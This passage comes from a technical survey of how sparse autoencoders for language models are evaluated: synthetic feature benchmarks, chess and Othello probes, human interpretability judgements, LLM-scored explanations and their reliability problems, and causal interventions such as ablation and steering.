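For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a warning sign that L0 is too low: a high average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that share parts of the same features should have more similar directions, and in the toy model this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the latents worked best as classifiers at roughly that same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse. The evidence is suggestive, but the curve for one layer of Gemma is nearly flat over a wide range of L0. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

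Setting L0 too high can also prevent an SAE from recovering the true features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a small network that had compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and kept 22 of them, with about one of the 22 active at a time. A TopK SAE with 4 active latents matched the directions of all 22 features with scores above 0.9. With 13 active latents, it matched only 11% of them, although its reconstruction error was about 34 times lower. A latent can also closely match a feature's direction but never fire when that feature is present.

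### SynthSAEBench

These toy datasets lack most of the structure of language. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger standard test, and the one on which BeFOND did well. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time and frequencies from 0.05% to 40%. Two thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do under "animal". Weaker correlations also link features across the whole set. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features to learn.

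The benchmark has two main scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between latents and features when they are paired one to one to maximize total similarity. F1 measures whether each latent fires when its matching feature is active.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores despite poor reconstruction, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but no design came close to perfect. Linear probes trained on labelled examples reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so most of what the SAEs missed could be detected linearly.

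Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best but scored badly on both MCC and F1. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the explained variance of these SAEs rose while their other scores fell, apparently because they were exploiting accidental overlaps between features. More elaborate encoding isn't always harmful. BeFOND also computes its codes step by step, but its MCC fell only modestly as the features became more crowded.

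Matryoshka SAEs ranked first on SynthSAEBench but failed, along with BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, on the data of Korznikov and colleagues. Those data had no hierarchy for the nested dictionaries to exploit and had far more interference than SynthSAEBench. By the same rough estimate as before, interference would make hardly any inactive feature in SynthSAEBench look as strong as an active one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that such comparisons show recovery only for data generated in the chosen way, and that the percentage recovered depends on the rule for matching latents to features.

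Known features also make it possible to check other benchmarks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, with MCCs from 0.56 to 0.79, and added a perfect dictionary made of the 4,096 most frequent true features. Chanin then ran synthetic versions of three tests from SAEBench:

- Sparse probing predicts a concept from a few latents. It tracked MCC reasonably well, but with 16 latents nearly every SAE scored above 99% on single features, which left little room to tell them apart.
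- Targeted probe perturbation measures whether ablating latents damages one classifier and spares related ones. At its standard setting, its correlation with MCC was about zero.
- Spurious correlation removal measures whether ablating latents removes a bias from a classifier. It ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones, which is hard to excuse.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower bound, meaning that an SAE that fails when the features are sparse linear directions is unlikely to work on a language model. This is mostly fair, but synthetic directions don't depend on which features occur together, whereas training might arrange a real network's features so that they interfere less. Some synthetic data may therefore be harder for an SAE than real activations.

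Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence than failure. The benchmark contains no features like the circle that represents weekdays in GPT-2. Its creators estimate that its features overlap as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but they acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has or how strongly those features correlate.

### Chess and Othello

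Researchers can avoid inventing data by using a trained network, provided they can compute some of what it represents. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 20 million random games of Othello and the other from 16 million human games of chess. Earlier work had shown that linear probes could read the board state from the models' activations.

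The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and tested them on statements such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these statements (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and Othello has 128. Coverage is the average F1 score across all statements, using the latent that best predicts each one. Board reconstruction tests whether the latents together give the whole position. It uses 1,000 games to find latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate that a statement is true, then uses those latents to fill in the boards of 1,000 other games.

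| Best result | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the two scores indicates that the SAEs captured most of the position without dividing it square by square. A latent that fires only for a common arrangement of several pieces helps to reconstruct the board, but it predicts no single square well because it doesn't fire when the same piece is on that square in a different arrangement. The probes show that information about single squares was available, but they can't show that the network itself works one square at a time.

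These scores also showed differences that the usual metrics did not. SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher on the boards than SAEs with 4,096, although their L0 and loss recovered were about the same.

The results depend heavily on which statements about the board are used to score the latents. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents tended to represent the board from the point of view of the player to move ("my king is pinned", not "the white king is pinned"). If they had scored latents on statements about white and black pieces across all moves, even a dictionary with the network's own units would have done badly. They avoided this problem by using only activations from just before White's moves.

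### A supervised dictionary for one task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, applied this approach to English text. They used a task in which GPT-2 Small should complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model does this and found that three attributes matter: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

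The researchers built a dictionary directly from these attributes. The vector for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. An activation is approximately the overall average plus three such vectors, one per attribute. To change Mary to Anna, one subtracts the Mary vector and adds the Anna vector.

This dictionary set the standard for three tests:

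- Approximation: does the model still perform the task when reconstructions replace its activations, and does it fail when they are removed?
- Control: does editing an attribute have the same effect as substituting the activation from a prompt where that attribute really is different?
- Interpretability: do dictionary entries correspond to the attributes or simple combinations of them, and do those entries have the effects one would expect?

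The supervised dictionary approximated the activations well, and its edits gave the same prediction as the real substitution more than 80% of the time. It passes the basic interpretability test by construction.

The control test can be run on SAEs without interpreting their latents. For each pair of prompts, a search picks a few latents to remove or add to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. In SAEs trained only on text from the task, editing up to six latents could change the order of the names but had limited success in changing the single name. SAEs trained on general text often needed 32 or more edits, and did about as well as task SAEs with decoder directions frozen at random values. The interpretability results were better than the control results. Many latents matched the attributes or combinations of them, and in the task SAEs, keeping only the latents with an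 F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance.

The SAEs also failed in a way that reconstruction error would not reveal. One attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) used both names, and ablating either name's information had a similar effect on the output. Yet the SAEs found many latents for the name that appeared once and few for the repeated name, whose vectors were somewhat shorter. This small difference in magnitude was enough for the SAEs to largely miss a feature that the network was using. Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion and reproduced it in a toy model.

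Both 2024 studies are now mainly of historical interest, since they used small models and early SAE designs, and Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively. A more lasting limitation is that people chose the attributes in Makelov and colleagues' supervised dictionary. The SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two values, into many latents with no clear meaning. This could be an error, or the network could represent distinctions that the supervised vectors average away. The supervised edits succeeded, so the task doesn't need such distinctions, but the same activations may also carry information for other tasks.

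## Human judgement of learned features

Nobody has a list of the features in a full-sized language model to check an SAE's latents against, so researchers often ask people to judge the latents. They show someone passages on which a latent fires and ask whether the passages have anything in common. This tests whether the latent is coherent, meaning that it responds to one describable thing.

Most of these studies use one of two designs. In a blinded rating, people say whether a latent is interpretable without knowing which SAE it came from. In a forced choice, they pick out an example that doesn't belong with the others. Ratings show whether people think they see a pattern, so a rater who imagines a pattern counts as much as one who finds a real one. A forced choice, unlike a rating, has a right answer, and people can find it even when they can't put the pattern into words.

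### Blinded ratings

Two rating studies from 2024 compared SAE designs to find out whether newer ones, which gave better reconstructions at the same L0, had latents that were harder to understand.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested Gated SAEs in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. These SAEs calculate separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and apply the L1 penalty only to whether it fires. Five people rated 150 latents from SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from SAEs on Gemma-7B. Half the latents came from Gated SAEs and half from standard ones. For each latent, raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether some explanation fitted its behaviour, especially on its strongest examples.

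The researchers scored these answers 2, 1 and 0. They compared each rater's scores for Gated and standard latents from the same layer and part of the model, so that a strict rater would affect both designs equally. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.06. This is good evidence that Gated latents were no worse than standard ones, but weak evidence that they were better. In a follow-up breakdown, the difference was clear only for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, where it was 0.40, and was close to zero for the other two kinds of activation.

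*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) then compared Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, for 405 ratings in total. This time the raters saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths and decided whether the latent was mostly monosemantic. The proportions of "yes", "maybe" and "no" answers were similar for all three designs.

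The study was too small to detect anything but large differences between designs. Each design received 135 ratings. If about half were "yes", two designs would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The ratings were also spread across three layers, three parts of the model and three levels of sparsity, and each SAE contributed only five of its roughly 131,000 latents. Raters may also apply different standards, since tests in the Gated study weakly suggested that judgements differed between raters.

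More raters would make the comparison more precise, but they would still be judging only whether each latent is interpretable. Someone who sees a "blue square" latent will call it interpretable whether or not the network represents colour and shape separately. Two designs could therefore get the same ratings even if one merged features far more often.

### Finding the intruder

The forced-choice test for SAEs comes from research on topic models, statistical methods that group words by the documents they appear in. In 2009, Chang and others tested such groups by adding a word that didn't belong and asking people to find it. The added word is easy to find in "dog, horse, teaspoon, rabbit, cat", but much harder to find if the original words have no common theme. Later studies of image networks showed people two images and asked which one strongly activated a given unit.

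Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to latents, using passages instead of words:

1. Divide the latent's activations into ten equal groups by strength (deciles), and choose one group at random.
2. Draw four passages from that group, each 32 tokens long.
3. Draw an intruder, a passage that activates other latents but not this one.
4. Highlight the tokens on which the latent fires, and highlight a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.
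5. Ask the judge which of the five passages is the intruder.

A latent's score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over the deciles. Guessing would give 20%.

Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges themselves, testing 56 latents from four TopK SAEs on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Their accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% for the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. If a judge guesses whenever they don't recognise the intruder, 65% accuracy means they recognise it about 56% of the time.

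Because each question had a right answer, the judges couldn't raise the scores by being generous. But they had much more experience with SAEs than most people, and less experienced judges might do worse. The scores for single latents are also imprecise, since most are based on only 10 to 20 questions. With ten questions, a latent whose true accuracy is 65% could easily score 50% or 80%.

The researchers gave the same test to Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from 2024, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude's had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. A good language model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a second person on this task. A weak model is too inaccurate to use this way. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, so a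 low score from it is weak evidence about the latent. Detection and fuzzing, two automated scores that depend on written explanations, agreed less closely with the human results, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.69.

However, a high score doesn't show that a latent has only one meaning. Suppose a latent fires equally often on tennis and on tax law, and the intruder is about neither. Half the time, the four passages are all on one topic or split two and two, so the intruder is the only passage that matches no other. The rest of the time, they split three and one, and the judge has to guess which of the two unmatched passages is the intruder. A perfect judge would therefore score 75% on this latent, more than the average latent scored in the experiment.

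### Predicting where a latent will fire

In two studies from 2026, participants had the harder task of working out what a latent responds to and then predicting its behaviour on new examples. The main aim was to check whether a language model could do this in their place.

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a training penalty that discourages splitting and absorption. To check their automated interpretability scores, they had three annotators examine 30 latents from Gemma-2-2B SAEs trained with and without the penalty. For each latent, an annotator read passages that activated it, wrote a one-sentence explanation, and marked which of 15 new passages should activate it. GPT-5-mini did the same task, and its 450 predictions matched each annotator's 97.3% of the time on average.

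That figure is less impressive because many of the predictions were easy. In one example from the paper, the explanation is about round shapes, and most of the 15 passages are about unrelated things such as Facebook or a list of countries. The correlation between human and GPT-5-mini scores is more informative. It averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

The task also doesn't seem to detect the faults that the penalty was meant to fix. Jin and colleagues found less absorption in SAEs trained with the penalty, but GPT-5-mini's average score was almost the same, at 0.924 with the penalty and 0.921 without it. People would probably miss the difference too, because a latent for words that start with S can look clear on the passages where it fires, and a test with 15 passages is unlikely to include "short" or another S word on which it doesn't fire.

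Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, ran a similar check on SAEs for image models. They divided each bird photograph into 16 squares and marked each square as low, medium or high according to how strongly a latent fired on it. Participants saw five photographs, described what the latent responded to, and then predicted its strength on every square of ten more.

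The study used only two latents, one for tree branches and one for water. Most participants identified both, but they found it harder to predict how strongly each latent activated. The average correlation between predicted and actual strengths was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. A language model given written captions of the squares did better, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.88.

The evidence that the model's scores track human ones is weak. Over the 14 photographs that allowed a comparison, the correlation was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The researchers also excluded participants whose explanations were missing or very vague for both latents, which left 16 of the original 21. This probably made the latents look clearer than they are, since a participant's failure to find a pattern is evidence that the latent is hard to interpret.

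Chiaburu and colleagues then used the language model to score up to 200 latents in each of 27 SAEs. The SAEs explained 0.89 to 0.99 of the variance, but their average interpretability scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. So good reconstruction did not guarantee interpretable latents, although this finding comes from the automated scores, not from the participants. Most of these SAEs were also hardly sparse. The standard ones had about half of their 12,288 latents active on each image patch, and the TopK ones had a fifth. Matching pursuit SAEs, with about 100 active latents, had the highest average scores. Sparser versions of the other designs might also have scored higher.

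### When the strongest examples mislead

Even when people agree on a feature's pattern, that pattern may be specific to the examples they saw. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes how a neuron in BERT could appear to represent one simple concept when it actually represented something much more complex. The neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023). The illusion also affected directions that combine many neurons, so SAE latents could have the same problem.

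One reason raters mislabel latents is that any collection of text covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. Suppose a latent responds to short capitalised phrases. Its strongest examples would mostly be song titles in a collection of music reviews, but ship names in naval histories. A rater who saw only the music reviews would confidently but wrongly label the latent "song titles".

The other cause is the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences from the same dataset cluster together, so the sentences farthest along a direction may resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with that direction.

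It helps to judge latents across the whole range of activation strengths. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent was much less specific to Arabic when it fired weakly. In the intruder test, accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest activations than for the weakest. For the best latents, though, judges could still find the intruder more than 75% of the time when activations were weak.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different activation decile. When that passage came from the lowest decile and the other four from the highest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. If latents only registered whether something was present, strong and weak examples would look alike and the judge would do no better than chance. Many latents must therefore respond to something different, or less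 definite, when they fire weakly. A feature that comes in degrees could explain some of this, but then a strong example should also stand out among weak ones, and it didn't.

Examples from across the whole range aren't enough if they all come from one collection, so the latent also needs testing on others. For example, participants in the vision study saw only bird photographs. A latent that fires on branches in those photographs might also fire on power lines or antlers, and the study can't rule that out.

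### Patterns people can see

A latent could pass all of these tests even if the network's later layers didn't use it, because the tests only compare the latent's activity with the content of text or images. None of them changes the latent to see what happens to the output. In their study of Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations do not test whether the dictionaries contain variables with a causal role in the model's computation. Text also contains many patterns that are unrelated to how the SAE was trained, and in the JumpReLU study, even an SAE with random, untrained weights got automated interpretability scores clearly above zero, though much lower than those of trained SAEs.

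Judges can also make the opposite error, because a network may use features that people don't recognise. Paulo and Belrose partly allow for this by not requiring a judge to put the pattern into words, but the judge still has to notice it. For example, someone looking for latents for white and black pieces in a chess model might see a "my king is in check" latent fire for White in one position and for Black in the next, and conclude that it has no consistent meaning.

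## Explanations written and scored by language models

A dictionary can hold more than 100,000 latents, too many for people to examine, so researchers usually have one language model write an explanation of each latent and another model test it. OpenAI researchers introduced this method for neurons in 2023, and the resulting auto-interpretability scores are now the usual evidence that a dictionary's latents are coherent. The method is fairly cheap. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) quotes estimates of about $600 to $3,600 for scoring 100,000 latents with a 70-billion-parameter model, depending on the type of score.

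A high score is good evidence of coherence only if repeating the test gives a similar score and the scoring model could not have reached that score without the explanation. Work published in 2026 found problems with both conditions.

### From examples to a score

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, used a typical version of the pipeline:

1. Run 10,000 short passages through the network and the SAE, and record how strongly the latent fires.
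2. Show a language model, the explainer, ten passages on which the latent fires strongly, and ask for a description of one or two sentences.
3. Give the description to a second model, the scorer, together with passages but no activations, and ask it to predict the latent's behaviour.
4. Compare the scorer's answers with the real activations.

There are four common scores, which differ mainly in what the scorer has to do:

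- Simulation: the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.
- Detection: the scorer sorts whole passages into those that activate the latent and those that don't.
- Fuzzing: the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.
- Purity: the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept in the explanation. The score is high if the latent fires most strongly on the passages that express it.

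Detection and fuzzing scores amount to balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on true cases and on false ones, so guessing gives 0.5. Purity is an average precision, where the precision at a given rank is the share of passages down to that rank that express the concept. If three of five passages express the concept and they rank first, second and fourth by activation, the precision at those ranks is 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity is their average, 0.92.

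An explanation's score also depends on the test passages. Detection often compares activating passages with random ones. Random text rarely contains mathematics, so for a latent that fires only on algebra, "mathematics" would score about as well as "algebra". Zhang and Wang describe a worse case, in which all the test passages are random. A latent may fire only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, and the sample may contain neither. The explanation "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, because the scorer correctly predicts that the latent never fires on those passages.

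All four scores concern when a latent fires, and explaining what it does to the network's output takes other methods.

### Repeating the test

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when someone changes an incidental part of the pipeline. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with roughly 100 to 270 latents in each condition. They varied four things, one at a time:

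- the text collection (two sources of general web text, Wikipedia, and computer code)
- the random draw of ten passages from the 100 that activate the latent most
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)

For comparison, they also scored three SAE designs with everything else fixed.

Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation. This is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents, as opposed to changes in the same latent's score from one run to the next. It is 1 if every latent gets the same score each time, and around 0 if a latent's score in one run is no guide to its score in another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values over 0.75 are good. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

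| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Simulation and detection scores barely depend on how the explanation is worded, but they depend heavily on which passages are in the test. Fuzzing scores were unreliable throughout. The test setup may be partly responsible, because average fuzzing scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, close to guessing. If nearly every latent scores at chance, there are few real differences between latents to measure.

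The pipeline choices together explained more of the variance than SAE design for every score on both models. In their main text, van der Ben and colleagues attribute 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M to the random draw alone and less than 7% to SAE design, but their full table lists 50% and 2%. Design had its largest share, 15%, in detection scores on Apertus-8B, where the text collection accounted for 46%. The shares for the five factors add up to about 100%, so they leave out differences between latents. The study sampled only three designs, and including a much better or worse one would have raised the share for design.

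The draw effect is suspiciously large. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Each average covers about 240 latents, so luck in sampling passages for individual latents should mostly have cancelled out. On Apertus-8B, which has different latents, the averages followed almost the same pattern, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Each draw probably had something in common across all latents, such as a random seed that picked passages of the same ranks in the same order. If so, the 59% overstates the effect of ordinary sampling luck.

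The latents' rankings were also unstable, which would not happen if every score shifted equally. Two lists of ten latents chosen at random from 240 would share 0.4 latents on average. The top tens by simulation score in two different draws shared no more than that. The top tens by detection score shared about twice as many, which is still less than one latent. When only the wording changed, about nine of the top ten by detection score stayed the same. Choosing the highest-scoring latents for closer study after a single draw is therefore more or less random.

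Similar explanations can get very different scores. For one Pythia-160M latent, the explainer wrote the same description in three of the five draws: "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The difference must have come from the test passages or from randomness in the scorer. The study's simulation prompt calls for one number per passage instead of one per token, so each correlation may also be calculated from very few points.

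Low agreement between text collections is harder to interpret, because a latent may really behave differently on code and on encyclopedia articles. However, agreement was also poor between the two collections of general web text. In a related case, the explainer described one Apertus-8B latent as responding to headings in one collection, to attributed statements in Wikipedia, and to assembly code in the code collection. These explanations had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82, and van der Ben and colleagues count the latent as stable. But someone who used only one collection would have had a well-scored explanation that missed most of what the latent does, as with the BERT neurons that seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset.

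Which SAE design ranks higher can also depend on the scoring method. On Pythia-160M, the standard SAE scored higher than the Matryoshka SAE in simulation (0.76 to 0.60) but slightly lower in detection (0.66 to 0.68). Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws and reporting either the intraclass correlation or the overlap between top-ranked latents. Running both SAEs through the same pipeline, rather than comparing published scores from two studies, also removes some of the noise.

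### Counting marks instead of reading

Even a perfectly repeatable score can be a poor measure of the explanation if the test items give away the answers. Varying the set-up can't expose a giveaway that every version shares. Chen looked for giveaways directly, mainly in data from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE latents with their explanations and scores.

Each fuzzing test that Neuronpedia stores for one GPT-2 SAE has 20 passages that activate the latent and 5 that don't. In each activating passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the passage's maximum. In each non-activating passage, it marks as many tokens as are active in the average activating passage, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the software leaves unmarked in the activating passages, so the non-activating passages usually have more marks (3.6 on average,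 compared with 1.9).

Chen tested a rule that answers "no" when a passage has exactly n marks and "yes" otherwise. The rule uses neither the explanation nor the text. Over 1,001 stored runs on 500 randomly chosen latents, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language-model scorers averaged 0.838. In one run, every non-activating passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so the rule got all 25 right. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, but Chen rebuilt them from the scoring code, which also reproduced the order of items in every stored run.

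The comparison favours the rule because Chen gives it n, which the software calculates from the latent's activations and the scorers never receive. A second rule, which needs only the marks, answers "yes" if a passage has fewer marks than the largest number in the run. It scored 0.905. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, and so fixed it in advance for a test on 500 new latents. It scored 0.902 there, against 0.844 for the language models.

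For Gemma-2-2B, it is unclear whether the second rule beats the language models, because Neuronpedia had only 27 suitable runs on 12 latents. The second rule scored 0.837 and the language models 0.794, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.13 to 0.17. The rule that is given n scored 0.981 on those runs, clearly better than the language models.

Simulation tests can reveal the answer in a different way, through token position. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages to 17 tokens around the latent's strongest activation, so 91% of activating passages peak on the middle (ninth) token. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for all the others gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. Llama 3.1 8B's predictions, made using the explanations, had a correlation of only 0.39 on a sample of these passages.

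Scorers could exploit these giveaways, but real ones may not. Chen had Llama 3.1 70B repeat the fuzzing test after giving each non-activating passage the same marks as an activating one. The first counting rule fell to 0.499, but Llama's accuracy, 0.861 on the original items, changed by only 0.001, so Llama had not been counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have relied on position, since it accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, but those passages may also be harder to judge.

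Chen notes that the results don't show that published rankings of latents or dictionaries are wrong. For 49 GPT-2 latents, scores on Neuronpedia's passages and on newly cut passages had a rank correlation of 0.73. Removing the mark giveaway also barely changed the gap in Llama's scores between two Gemma dictionaries. This is weak reassurance, because when Chen planted a position giveaway in the data, scores rose but the ranking hardly changed. It is therefore unknown whether the ranking test would detect a real reordering.

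The proposed remedy is to report, beside every score, the best score that any rule that doesn't use the explanation gets on the same items. Chen would count a score as evidence about an explanation only if it is higher than the scores of all such rules and drops to their level or below when another latent's explanation is swapped in. Chen also recommends cutting passages at random positions and giving both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks.

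At least one scorer can meet this standard. Jev is a commercial model that chooses among set answers. On passages cut at random positions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it used the right explanation and 0.01 when it used the wrong one. The position rules scored about zero. An explanation can therefore carry information about a latent. The latent may still not reflect anything the network learned, because SAEs trained on random networks score close to ordinary SAEs.

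### Writing text to fit the explanation

Another test replaces prepared items with new text that a language model writes to fit the explanation. Researchers then check whether the latent fires on this text. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the results of this test to train an explainer. The explainer proposed several explanations for each latent, and training favoured those whose generated text activated the latent most strongly over plausible ones whose text activated it less.

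For one latent in Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia's explanation mentioned web development and programming instructions, but text written to fit it didn't activate the latent at all. The trained explainer's version named the Dart programming language, and text written to fit that activated the latent more strongly than any example Neuronpedia had recorded. This is good evidence that the latent responds to what the second explanation describes, but it may also respond to other things. The explanation "tennis" would pass this test even if the latent also fired on tax law. The training signal makes this problem worse because it uses only the highest activation among the generated texts, which rewards finding one strong trigger.

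### Weighting latents by their activity

Even with a sound score for each latent, we still need a way to score the whole dictionary. Zhang and Wang derive five requirements from the dictionary's purpose, which is to let people explain the network's behaviour in meaningful units. Ideally, concepts and latents would match one to one, and four of the requirements (non-redundancy, completeness, monosemanticity and no dead units) follow from this. The fifth is that few latents are active on any given input, because nobody can follow an explanation with a thousand terms.

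A dictionary with fewer latents than there are concepts must omit or merge some concepts, and one with more must duplicate some or leave latents unused. This argument assumes a definite list of concepts at a chosen level of detail, which people who doubt that canonical units exist would dispute.

Zhang and Wang argue that a dictionary's average score should give more weight to latents that supply more of the activation, because misreading them distorts more of each explanation. They define a latent's dominance on an input as its activation divided by the sum of all latents' activations, and average this over inputs.

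Suppose a dictionary has 100 latents. Four of them supply 40% of the activation and have an interpretability score of 0.4 each, while the other 96 supply 60% and score 0.8 each. The plain average is (4 × 0.4 + 96 × 0.8)/100 = 0.78. The average weighted by activation is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.64. A second dictionary whose latents all score 0.75 would rank below the first on the plain average but above it on the weighted one.

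To look for this pattern in real SAEs, Zhang and Wang ranked the latents in each dictionary by dominance, divided them into quarters and sampled 20 from each. For each sampled latent, a language model wrote an explanation and then used it to rank three passages by how strongly they activate the latent. The score is the share of questions with the order exactly right, so guessing gives 17%. The test avoids the Socrates problem because each question includes a high, a middling and a low activation. In a check with 80 artificial latents, it scored the correct explanation higher than one with the high and middling cases reversed for all 80, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

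Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, and the other three quarters scored 64.1%. The gap persisted when the researchers allowed longer explanations, compared latents that fire equally often, or changed the explainer and the judge. In SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, where the scoring used no language model, dominant latents were also less likely to fire within a single concept.

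The gap is real but small. Even if the most dominant quarter supplied all the activation, weighting latents by activation would lower the average dictionary's score only from about 63.5% to 61.8%. The gap is larger for BatchTopK SAEs, whose most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and least dominant quarter 69.9%. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no significant gap. Averaging over quarters could also hide lower scores among the few most dominant latents.

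Chen's check would be useful here too. In Zhang and Wang's description of the test, the passages are labelled A, B and C, and the correct order is always A, B, C. Unless the software shuffles the passages first, a judge could get every question right by always giving that answer. That would inflate all the scores, but it wouldn't by itself explain why dominant latents score lower.

Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the typical SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose" rarely fire together, yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Each could get a clear explanation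 and a high score, even though they change the activations in similar directions, because the overlap is visible only when the two are compared.

Dominance measures a latent's share of the SAE's activation, not its effect on the output, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation.

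## Whether changing a feature changes the model's output

A latent can supply much of an SAE's activation without affecting what the model predicts. To test whether later layers use a latent, researchers change its contribution while the model runs and measure how the output changes, as Bricken and colleagues did with their Arabic latent. This is the most direct evidence of use, but the results can mislead. Removing a latent may have no effect because other latents carry the same information, and a large enough push along a meaningless direction may change the output.

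### Four ways to change a latent

Let x be the activation vector at one token, fⱼ the activation of latent j there, and dⱼ its decoder direction. The common interventions replace x with a new vector x′:

- Zero-ablation removes the latent's contribution: x′ = x − fⱼdⱼ
- Mean-ablation sets the latent to its average value mⱼ over some set of prompts: x′ = x + (mⱼ − fⱼ)dⱼ
- Patching gives the latent the value f*ⱼ that it has on another prompt: x′ = x + (f*ⱼ − fⱼ)dⱼ
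- Steering adds a fixed amount c of the direction, whether or not the latent is firing: x′ = x + c dⱼ

The rest of the model then runs from x′. If F is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, the effect is F(x′) − F(x). Zero-ablation has no effect on inputs where the latent is inactive, but the other three interventions can still change the output there.

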